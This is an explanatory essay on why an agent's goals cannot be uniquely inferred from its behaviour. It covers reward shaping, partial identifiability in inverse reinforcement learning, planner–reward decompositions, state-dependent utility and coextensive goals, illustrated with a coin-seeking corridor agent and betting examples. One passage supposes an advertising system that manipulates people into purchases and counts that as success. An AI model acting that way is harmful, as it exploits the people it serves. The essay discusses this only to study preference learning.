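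Taken at face value, the original reward function describes an agent that wants a coin. The shaped one seems to describe an agent that hates leaving cell 3 and values getting back there more than four times as much as the coin. Yet the two agents act alike wherever they start. Cell 3 and the number 5 are arbitrary choices, and the observer could choose a different potential for each of the 20 combinations of agent and coin positions. The only exception is the end of the round, where the potential must stay at zero. If the coin's cell had a potential of −2, the reward for reaching the coin would fall from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, and the agent would stay away from it.

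Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplication by a positive number, potential shaping is the only kind of change to the reward function guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when we know nothing about the environment. Someone who has observed the agent in a single known environment has to allow for many more changes, because a reward function can make the policy optimal in that environment but not in others.

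### What different kinds of data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to describe how precisely a given kind of data can identify a reward function. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data an observer would collect with unlimited time. For example, f might return the agent's optimal policy, or the choices of a person who repeatedly compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions). If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of this data can distinguish R1 from R2. So f sorts all possible reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the paper calls this sorting the invariance partition of f. The observer can find out which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

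The uses of a reward function can also be described as functions of the reward. Computing a policy for a robot, for example, is a function g of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for this purpose as long as g gives the same policy for all the reward functions in a group.

The table gives some of their results for a fixed environment. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory, even a single move or none at all.

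| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping; changes that keep each action's average reward the same | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to the rewards for impossible moves | Yes |
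| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states; changes to the rewards for moves that can never come up | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Multiplication by a positive number, or in some environments any change that keeps the order and signs of the rewards; changes to the rewards for impossible moves | Not always |

An optimal policy shows only which actions are best. In cell 3, right beats left by 0.171 under the coin reward, but the agent would act the same if the difference were 0.001 or 1,000. The observer can therefore shape the reward with any potentials, then make each inferior action worse by any amount, without changing the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues assume that when several actions tie for best, the agent takes each of them some of the time. If it always takes the same one, the observer also can't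 tell that there is a tie.

A noisily rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power β times the action's value, where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. In cell 3, going right is worth 0.171 more than going left, so with β = 10 the agent is about 5.5 times as likely to go right, and does so 85% of the time. The shaped reward gives the same difference and so the same 85%. If the coin were worth 2, the difference would double and the agent would go right 97% of the time. An observer can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to infer how much better one action is than another, which a perfect agent's choices never show. But the observer has to know β, since doubling the reward and halving β gives 85% again.

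Neither kind of policy shows how an action's reward depends on its result. Suppose an action leads to one of two cells with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either cell has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so both reward functions lead to the same choices. The reward for an impossible move, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 5, could be anything.

Comparisons can expose potential shaping because they aren't limited to the options an agent has in a single state. Under the coin reward, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a reward of 0, so a person whose choices follow the Boltzmann rule would choose it over doing nothing half the time. Under the shaped reward, the same step has a reward of −5, and the person would almost always choose to do nothing. The observer can learn the reward for every possible move from comparisons of fragments like these. If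 the person sees only whole trajectories, the observer can still detect a potential that differs between starting states. For instance, the shaped reward lowers the total by 5 for a trajectory that starts in cell 3 but doesn't change it for one that starts in cell 4.

People who never make mistakes reveal less in their comparisons, because they show only the order of the options, not the distances between them. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and x. The ranking is the same whether x is 1.5 or 3. But an agent choosing between a certain 1 and an even chance of 0 or x should take the certain 1 if x is 1.5, since the gamble is worth only 0.75, and should gamble if x is 3. So error-free rankings may not be enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. Asking the person to compare gambles as well would reveal those distances.

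How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants. An engineer who needs a robot to perform the demonstrated task in the same surroundings can use any reward function that fits an optimal policy. The ambiguity matters more to someone who wants to know what the agent values, because the coin reward and the shaped reward imply different values. Using the reward in a different environment is also risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data determine only the average reward of each action, the learned reward may imply any averages for actions whose effects have changed. For example, if the corridor floor becomes slippery and "right" sometimes moves the agent left, the reward for that slip starts to matter, and the old data don't constrain it. The result holds only if the reward can vary with the state the agent enters.

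Observers often see trajectories instead of the full policy. If an optimal agent always starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 5, it never visits cells 1 and 2. The rewards in those cells can then vary widely, as long as they are too low to make a detour worthwhile.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Most early work on inverse reinforcement learning used data from a fixed environment and aimed to mimic the agent there, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017). An experimenter who can change the environment can learn more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this experimenter to a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze. The paper considers rewards that depend only on the agent's state, and distinguishes two reasons why an observer can't identify them.

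No experiment can remove what Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability. In any environment, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give an agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, provided that the agent never stops collecting rewards. Amin and Singh regard these as the same reward in different units. Experiments also can't rule out a reward of zero in every state, since an agent that is indifferent to everything might happen to behave like one that isn't. They therefore require a method to find the right reward only for agents that are not indifferent.

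Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer hasn't tried the right environment. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a grid of squares always takes a shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only one with a reward, or square y may have a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Moving the walls reveals that y has a reward too. In another layout, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows how the two rewards compare.

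If the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a few experiments are enough. To compare two states, the experimenter gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the other state. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best one and another seven find the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent, in each remaining state, a choice between staying there and gambling on the best or the worst state. If the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and the agent's present state 0.3, the agent will accept a 50% chance of the best state but refuse a 25% chance, so the experimenter next tries 37.5%. Ten rounds of halving the interval determine every state's reward to within about 0.001, bringing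 the total to 24 experiments.

Real experimenters have less power than this. Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. They found it effective to choose each new maze so that the agent's response would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

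### Separating present rewards from future ones

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the agent is noisily rational. Their agent receives its reward plus a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for keeping its choices random. As a result, it takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. For such an agent they found a formula for all the reward functions that fit a policy π in one environment. The observer chooses any number v(s) as the value of each state, and the reward for taking action a in state s must then be

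f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state).

The corridor has 20 situations with two actions each, so the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy gives one independent probability for each situation, which leaves 20 numbers free, one value for each situation. The policy shows how good an action is overall, but doesn't separate the immediate reward from the value of whatever comes next. Cao and colleagues argue that many popular methods implicitly resolve this ambiguity by assuming, in effect, that the agent gives no weight to future rewards.

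Observing an agent under two discount factors can determine rewards that one discount factor leaves ambiguous. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward a now and a reward b one step later. If γ = 0.9 and the observer infers from the agent's choice probabilities that the value of taking a is 0.8 lower than that of waiting for b, then a − 0.9b = −0.8. If the agent is indifferent when γ = 0.5, then a − 0.5b = 0. Neither equation is enough alone, but together they give a = 1 and b = 2.

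Potential shaping also fails this test. The shaped corridor reward was designed for γ = 0.9. If an agent with γ = 0.5 had that reward, going right from cell 3 would be worth −5 + 0.5 = −4.5, while going left and then turning back would be worth −5 + 2.25 − 1.25 + 0.125 = −3.875. The agent would go left, whereas an agent with the same γ and the unshaped coin reward would still go right.

Cao and colleagues prove that the policies from two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This condition concerns pairs of functions w and w̃ for which, at every state and action, w(s) minus the discounted average of w over the next state in one environment equals the corresponding difference for w̃ in the other. The environments are value-distinguishing if, in every such pair, w or w̃ is constant across states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions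 for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the reward into the same new reward. The two policies can come from different agents if the agents have the same reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this kind of data in more detail.

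Environments that are too similar satisfy the condition but give unreliable answers. In the example with a and b, if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in one of the measured differences changes b by 0.025. If they are 0.9 and 0.89, the same error changes b by 1.

The theorem also relies on Cao and colleagues' assumption that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not separately on the next state. In the shaped corridor, the 4.5 for entering cell 3 must then be assigned to "right" in cell 2 and "left" in cell 4. If the experimenter swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent with this reward will shuttle between cells 1 and 2, collecting 4.5 each time it leaves cell 2, which would reveal the potential. But if the reward can depend on the cell the agent enters, the agent still gets the 4.5 for entering cell 3, and swapping the controls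 doesn't reveal the potential. Potential shaping then preserves the optimal policy however the experimenter rearranges the environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by considering only rewards that are functions of the current state, which excludes such potentials.

A deadline can replace a second environment, because an agent gives less weight to the future as time runs out. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues, show that the agent's changing behaviour before a deadline can identify a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant. The observer must know what the agent receives at the deadline, and the agent must be able to reach all the states in sufficiently varied ways. In a corridor with the coin in cell 5, an agent that starts in cell 1 can wait there by walking into the wall, and can reach any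 other cell within four moves, so a deadline of five steps is enough. If the agent could not wait, it would alternate between odd and even cells. Adding an amount c to the rewards of the odd cells and subtracting c/γ from those of the even ones would then leave its behaviour unchanged.

### Agents that change their minds

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward by the same factor. People seem to discount differently. In experiments they often reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer, which fits hyperbolic discounting better. A simple version divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for enjoying the benefits, each one step after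 the last. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 for going home. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

This person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A naïve agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. All three have the same reward function and discounting. An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would wrongly infer that the naïve agent got something out of joining, because a consistent agent would not otherwise pay for a membership and go straight home.

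The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to modified forms of potential shaping. These changes preserve the agent's own behaviour but not that of an agent that discounts differently. Suppose we want to know what the gym member would do if they discounted consistently with a factor of 0.9. By their theorem, for any reward function there is another that leads to the same observed behaviour but a different optimal policy for the consistent agent. This holds in nearly every environment where all rounds end within a fixed number of steps. For the hyperbolic rule used here, the only possible exception is a discount factor of 0.5, which gives a reward one step away the same weight as the rule does.

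### When the model of the agent is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any simple model of human choice will be wrong to some extent. They ask whether a small error in the model leads to a small or large error in the inferred reward, and derive exact conditions for how far the agent's policy can depart from the standard models before the inference fails.

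An error in β does little harm. If the corridor agent has β = 10 and the observer assumes 5, the observer will infer a coin worth 2 instead of 1, which changes only the units. A wrong discount factor is worse. Under the coin reward with γ = 0.9, moving right is worth 0.19 more than moving left in cell 4 and 0.171 more in cell 3. An observer who assumed γ = 0.5 would expect the difference in cell 3 to be half as large as in cell 4, whatever the coin was worth. It is actually 90% as large, so the observer would have to credit other cells or moves with rewards that the agent doesn't receive.

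Mistakes about the agent's options can also be serious. If the way left is blocked by a barrier the observer hasn't noticed, the agent's steps to the right are no evidence of a preference. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that such mistakes can be catastrophic. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who used models of human bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

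An observer with data from only one environment can't detect that a noisily rational model is wrong. The formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward function for every policy that assigns each action a nonzero probability, whatever produced the policy and whatever discount factor the observer assumes. With two environments, there may be no single reward function that fits both policies. The observer then learns that an assumption is wrong, but it could be the discount factor, the model of the agent's mistakes or the assumption that the reward stayed the same.

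## Explaining the same behaviour with different errors or beliefs

The corridor agent goes right on all 20 inputs and never turns left to get the coin. If the agent is competent, this suggests that it isn't after the coin. But it may be trying to get the coin and be bad at finding it, or it may believe that the coin is always to its right. Similarly, someone who loses at chess every week is probably still trying to win. An observer who allows for errors and false beliefs can't tell from behaviour alone which reward the agent is pursuing.

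### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies and represents the agent's rationality, errors and biases. The pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. In the corridor, a perfectly rational planner maps the coin reward to the policy "seek the coin", while a planner that never turns left maps the same reward to "go right".

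Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, and so can predict everything the agent will do. The observer only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives. Knowing the whole policy therefore rules out no reward function. It does rule out planners that wouldn't output the policy for any reward function, such as one that always goes left.

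Potential shaping changes the rewards but leaves the same actions best, so an observer who wants to help the agent in the same environment can ignore it. Here, however, the candidates include rewards that make opposite actions best. Watching the agent in more environments, as Amin and Singh did by moving walls, does not help, because it only lengthens the record and there is always a planner that outputs the longer record regardless of the reward.

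Suppose a robot can bring someone tea or coffee and knows only that the person's reward for each drink is between −1 and 1. Bringing the wrong drink could reduce the person's reward by as much as 2. If the robot chooses by tossing a coin, the worst expected loss is 1, half as much. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that when the reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below half the maximum.

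### Three degenerate pairs

Many of the compatible pairs are useless as explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three that exist for every policy and call them degenerate. For the agent that always goes right, they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward function | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs "go right" for any reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and goes right anyway |
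| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for going left | It hates what it does and always picks what it hates most |

For a more complicated policy, the greedy planner's reward function gives 1 for the recorded action in each situation and 0 for any other.

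The last two pairs are negatives of each other, and sensible explanations can be negated in the same way. If a rational agent that wants the coin fits the record, so does an agent that wants to avoid the coin and always chooses the worst action by its own standards. Both agents take the same action on every input, though we would normally reject the second description immediately.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

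Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. An observer could likewise prefer simple pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of the pair. A standard way to turn this into a preference is to halve a pair's prior probability for each extra bit of program length.

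They prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible. Given the shortest program for any compatible pair, a short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward, which gives the policy. Another turns the policy into a planner that always outputs it and adds a reward of zero, which gives the indifferent pair. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100. Similar instructions construct the other two degenerate pairs. They also prove that a pair and its negative have similar complexity, since a program can convert one into the other by changing two signs.

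These results are theorems only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. They also don't establish whether favouring simplicity leads to the wrong answer. The intended pair is the one that matches our judgements about what a person wants and where they go wrong. If it were the simplest pair, a degenerate pair 100 bits longer would start out 2^100 times less probable. To show that simplicity does lead to the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to claim that the intended pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. They present this as a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

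They argue mainly that the intended pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The intended pair would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the agent never makes a mistake in the first two and makes the worst possible one at every step in the third.

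Armstrong and Mindermann add that someone who knew the whole policy would still have to make many choices about what counts as a mistake. They support this with evidence that they acknowledge is not proof. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for extracting someone's goals from their behaviour.

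### Might the intended explanation be the simplest after all?

How simple a pair is depends on the programming language used to describe it. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the intended pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be very large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which their extra instructions add at most c bits to the shortest program for any pair. They leave the value of c to intuition, and which languages count as reasonable is still an open problem.

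The choice of language matters most for a pair and its negative, where a few bits may decide which is simpler. A language whose basic instruction is "find the largest" favours a planner that maximises reward, while one with "find the smallest" instead may favour the planner that minimises it.

Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Penalising long running times might rule out the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but not the indifferent pair, which takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. In the corridor, for example, the agent could be indifferent in odd-numbered cells and greedy in even-numbered ones.

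A more serious objection is that the conjecture's supporting arguments show only that the intended pair is complex. Human behaviour is also complex, so any program that generates all of it must be long. Perhaps the shortest way to specify everything a person would do is to specify what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Since a program for a degenerate pair must also generate the policy, the shortest one would then contain the intended pair and be slightly longer. Simplicity would therefore favour the intended pair.

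Physics has degenerate explanations too. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. But someone could instead propose a law that lists every event and needs no initial conditions, or initial conditions that list every event and a law that does nothing. Either would be only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the events. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, so it is fair to ask why the same reasoning should count against simplicity in psychology.

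One answer comes from a follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which points out that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions, physicists can use either. Two sets of preferences can also make the same predictions, but someone who acts on them has to choose between them. A robot that thinks the corridor agent wants the coin should bring it closer, while one that thinks the agent is trying to avoid the coin should take it away.

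Another answer is that the intended pair determines both what a person does and how far each action falls short of what they want. A program for the pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both the behaviour and the mistakes. It can be as short as a program for the behaviour alone only if there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. But if the shortest program for the behaviour already works by combining wants with errors, outputting the mistakes as well adds almost nothing to its length. Neither side has shown what the shortest program for human behaviour looks like. It might simulate neurons and have no separate parts for wants and errors, in which case favouring simple programs would not lead us to the intended pair.

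Choosing the simplest explanation sometimes gives the answer we would expect. The shortest program for the agent that always goes right is "go right". To say that it wants the coin but never turns left, we have to mention the coin and then explain why it makes no difference. Most people would probably leave the coin out. But we still can't tell from simplicity whether the agent likes going right, or dislikes it and always does what it dislikes.

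Observers may also know how an agent came about. If they know that training rewarded the corridor agent for reaching a coin that was always on the right, they may attribute its failure to turn left to lack of practice. But training can reward one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar problem for inferring human goals by treating our biases as strategies that worked well in the environments where our ancestors evolved. This would require assuming that our goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which Armstrong and Mindermann say is certainly false.

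We can also ask people what they want, but their answers are evidence against an indifferent planner only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about their wants. With that assumption, if someone says "I should be exercising instead of watching television", we have some reason to think that watching television is a mistake. We need the assumption because speaking is behaviour too. A complete record of behaviour includes everything the person would say, so an indifferent planner that outputs the whole record also outputs these words.

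### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann define a normative assumption as one about rewards or planners that observers can't deduce from observations alone, but that helps them choose between compatible pairs of planner and reward. They call it normative because it expresses a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They also see the need for assumptions about the planner as an instance of David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

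Suppose someone offers $12 for a box of chocolates after writing down the number 80, but only $8 after writing down 10. Most of us would assume that the number doesn't change what the chocolates are worth to them. This normative assumption implies that at least one of the offers is a mistake, though not which one. More offers of the same kind couldn't confirm the assumption, because someone who really did enjoy chocolates more after seeing a large number would make the same offers.

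The Boltzmann model of noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, because it specifies in advance what mistakes look like. It treats mistakes as random, so inference based on it will tend to count a person's repeated mistake as a preference. Some researchers allow for particular biases instead. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Their method restricts the hypothesis class to a few kinds of planner, so the result can be wrong if the person makes other kinds of errors.

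The choice of assumption matters when a system can influence the agent it is learning from. For example, an advertising system might show someone a manipulative advert, and the person might then buy the product. They could have acted rationally because they wanted the product, or the advert could have pushed them into acting against their own interests. A system that assumed people always buy what they want would count its manipulation as a success.

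People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share normative assumptions beyond simplicity. They hope researchers can find a minimal set of these assumptions from which an algorithm could learn the rest. A separate philosophical question is how far interpreting each other charitably is part of what it means to have a goal.

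### Opposite goals without any mistakes

Even a perfectly rational agent's choices may not reveal its goal, because they also depend on its beliefs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Bob can win only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. If she wants money, she probably expects to win because of the odds. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she probably takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the goals are opposites in this hand.

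If Alice were a program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would also help, because her beliefs would no longer be in doubt.

The corridor agent that always goes right is just as ambiguous. It may want the coin and believe the coin is always to its right, or want to avoid the coin and believe the coin is always to its left. Levine describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, lets an observer who knows an agent's goal work out its model of the world. The difficulty arises when the observer knows neither.

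### What bets reveal about beliefs

Economists have tried to find out what people believe by offering them bets. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband has been paralysed by an illness. She can pay $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays out $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. Buying it loses her $10,000 if he recovers and gains her $90,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering, because 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000.

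But she may value money more if he recovers. If each dollar is worth nine times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies that she gives him only a 50% chance of recovery. Economists call utility state-dependent when the value of a result depends on which state of the world occurs.

Offering her more bets doesn't solve the problem, because each row of this table leads to the same choices.

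| Her probability that he recovers | Value of $1 if he recovers | Product | Her probability that he doesn't | Value of $1 if he doesn't | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A bet that pays $10 if he recovers is worth 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10 in the first row and 0.25 × 4 × 10 = 10 in the second. A bet that pays $16 if he doesn't is worth 0.5 × 1 × 16 = 8 in the first row and 0.75 × 2/3 × 16 = 8 in the second. The third row also gives 10 and 8. Only the products affect her choices, so the three rows rank every possible bet in the same order.

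This works for any number of states. An observer can replace a person's probability μ(s) for a state s with another value μ̃(s) by multiplying the utility of every result in that state by μ(s)/μ̃(s). If none of the original probabilities is zero, the new ones can be any positive numbers that add up to 1. Even a complete record of her choices between bets therefore leaves her beliefs about his recovery almost entirely open.

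### Can behaviour test Savage's assumption?

This is compatible with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which gives unique probabilities only if utilities are required to be the same in every state. Savage considered choices between "acts", each of which assigns a result to every state, as a bet does. He proved that if a person's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, they choose as if maximising expected utility, and only one set of probabilities fits their choices with utilities of this kind. In the table, only the third row has such utilities, so Savage's method gives a probability of 2/3. This is wrong if the woman actually thinks her husband's chances are even. When Savage discussed the problem in letters with the economist Robert Aumann, he admitted that it was serious but was willing to live with it "until something better comes along".

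Some kinds of state-dependence do show up in people's choices. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops an example from those letters, in which Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks each outcome has a probability of 0.5. Suppose he would become more cautious without her, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet either on her death or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the bet on the other event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second bet. For a prize of $9, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death.

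This reversal violates Savage's axiom P4, which says that the size of the prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Baccelli also imagines that Mr Smith would renounce worldly things if his wife died, and would then prefer less money to more. This would violate axiom P3, which says that a person should rank results in the same order whatever happens. In both cases, an observer could tell from Mr Smith's choices that his utility depends on the state.

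But if his wife's death would halve the value of every dollar, Mr Smith would satisfy both axioms. His bets would not reveal the change, and an observer who assumed constant utility would conclude that he was more optimistic than he was. Baccelli's political expert is an extreme case. She expects a candidate to win but thinks the result would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter to her. She therefore has no reason to bet on his victory, and appears to think it impossible.

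Behaviour can therefore refute Savage's assumption but can't confirm it. Tsakas distinguishes state-independent preferences, which axioms such as P3 and P4 describe, from state-independent utilities. If a person's choices satisfy the axioms, they can be explained by a utility that is the same in every state, but observers can't tell from the choices whether that explanation is true. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls the assumption a convention with no consequences for choice. Frank Ramsey's earlier method has the same weakness, because it starts from an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, and observers can't establish that indifference from bets alone.

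An insurer who only wants to know which policies the woman will buy can ignore the differences between the rows of the table, since they all predict the same purchases. The differences matter to Mrs Smith if her husband is a surgeon and she wants his opinion on whether to have the operation. They also matter to anyone studying wishful thinking, who has to distinguish people who think a happy outcome is likely from people who would value money more if it happened.

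### Separating beliefs from desires

We can get more information by asking about imaginary situations. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify both a state and a prize, and proves that the two sets together can determine a unique probability. For example, we could ask the woman to imagine that her husband's chance of recovery is known to be 50%, and then ask how she would trade money in one outcome for money in the other. If her answers show that a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, only the first row of the table fits. But nobody can give her that choice in reality, so we have to rely on what she says she would do. Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices in some similar way.

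A person's ability to influence what happens can also help an observer identify her beliefs. Suppose the woman can improve her husband's chances by caring for him, and that she makes his chance of recovery 0.5 under one insurance contract and 0.8 under another. To explain her behaviour with different beliefs, an observer must multiply her probabilities of recovery by some number a and her probabilities of continued paralysis by some number b, then adjust the utilities to compensate. The new probabilities must add up to 1 under both contracts. The first contract gives 0.5a + 0.5b = 1, which allows any a between 0 and 2. The second gives 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, and the only solution to both equations is a = b = 1, which leaves her beliefs unchanged.

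In his 2019 paper, Baccelli proves a general version of this result. He also shows that beliefs can be identified in the same way without influence over events, when a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favourable one. The probabilities the person uses then vary from one bet to another. Both results assume that the value of money may depend on the state but not on which bet the person has chosen. Baccelli considers this assumption weaker than Savage's but open to a similar complaint. The original problem remains for people who maximise expected utility in the ordinary way and can't influence events.

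Tsakas instead proposes betting on something related, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a trial where he has a 50% chance of getting an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which treatment he had. We can offer her bets on the treatment that count only if he recovers. In that case a dollar is worth the same to her whichever treatment he had, so her choices reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. We then do the same for the case where he stays paralysed.

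Suppose her bets show that if he recovered, she would be 80% confident he had received the drug, and if he didn't, she would be 40% confident. If q is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) must equal the known 50% chance of getting the drug, so q = 0.25. Her probability that he recovers and had the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since half of all patients get the placebo, she must think his chance of recovery without the drug is 0.05/0.5, or 10%.

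The calculation requires her confidence that he had the drug to differ between the two outcomes, which can be checked from her bets. It also assumes that she is indifferent to the treatment itself, accepts the 50% figure, and thinks a placebo leaves his chances unchanged, none of which her bets can test. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are still much easier to defend than the one they replace, that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers.

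## Goals that coincide on every possible input

An observer who knows an agent's beliefs, its errors and the exact reward it assigns to every outcome might still not know what it wants. If the coin is the only yellow thing in the corridor, "seek coins" and "seek yellow things" require the same action on all 20 inputs. These goals are coextensive, meaning that their descriptions differ but they require the same action on every possible input.

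The two goals have the same reward function, which assigns 1 to reaching the coin's cell and 0 to everything else. Amin and Singh's experiments with gambles could confirm numbers like these to any precision, but the reward for reaching that cell would be 1 whether the agent values the coin or its colour.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor uses a standard example in *Against Darwinism* to show why the description matters. Someone can believe that Venus is the Morning Star without believing that it is the Evening Star, although both names refer to Venus. Wanting also depends on the description. If all the coins are yellow and all the yellow things are coins, anyone who picks up a coin also picks up a yellow thing, but someone who wants a coin need not want a yellow thing.

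### Silver coins and yellow balls

An experimenter can separate these two goals by painting the coin silver and adding a yellow ball. Placing the agent, the coin and the ball in different cells gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 new inputs. In 20 of them, the coin and the ball are on opposite sides of the agent, so the two goals require opposite moves. In the other 40, both are on the same side, so the goals still require the same move.

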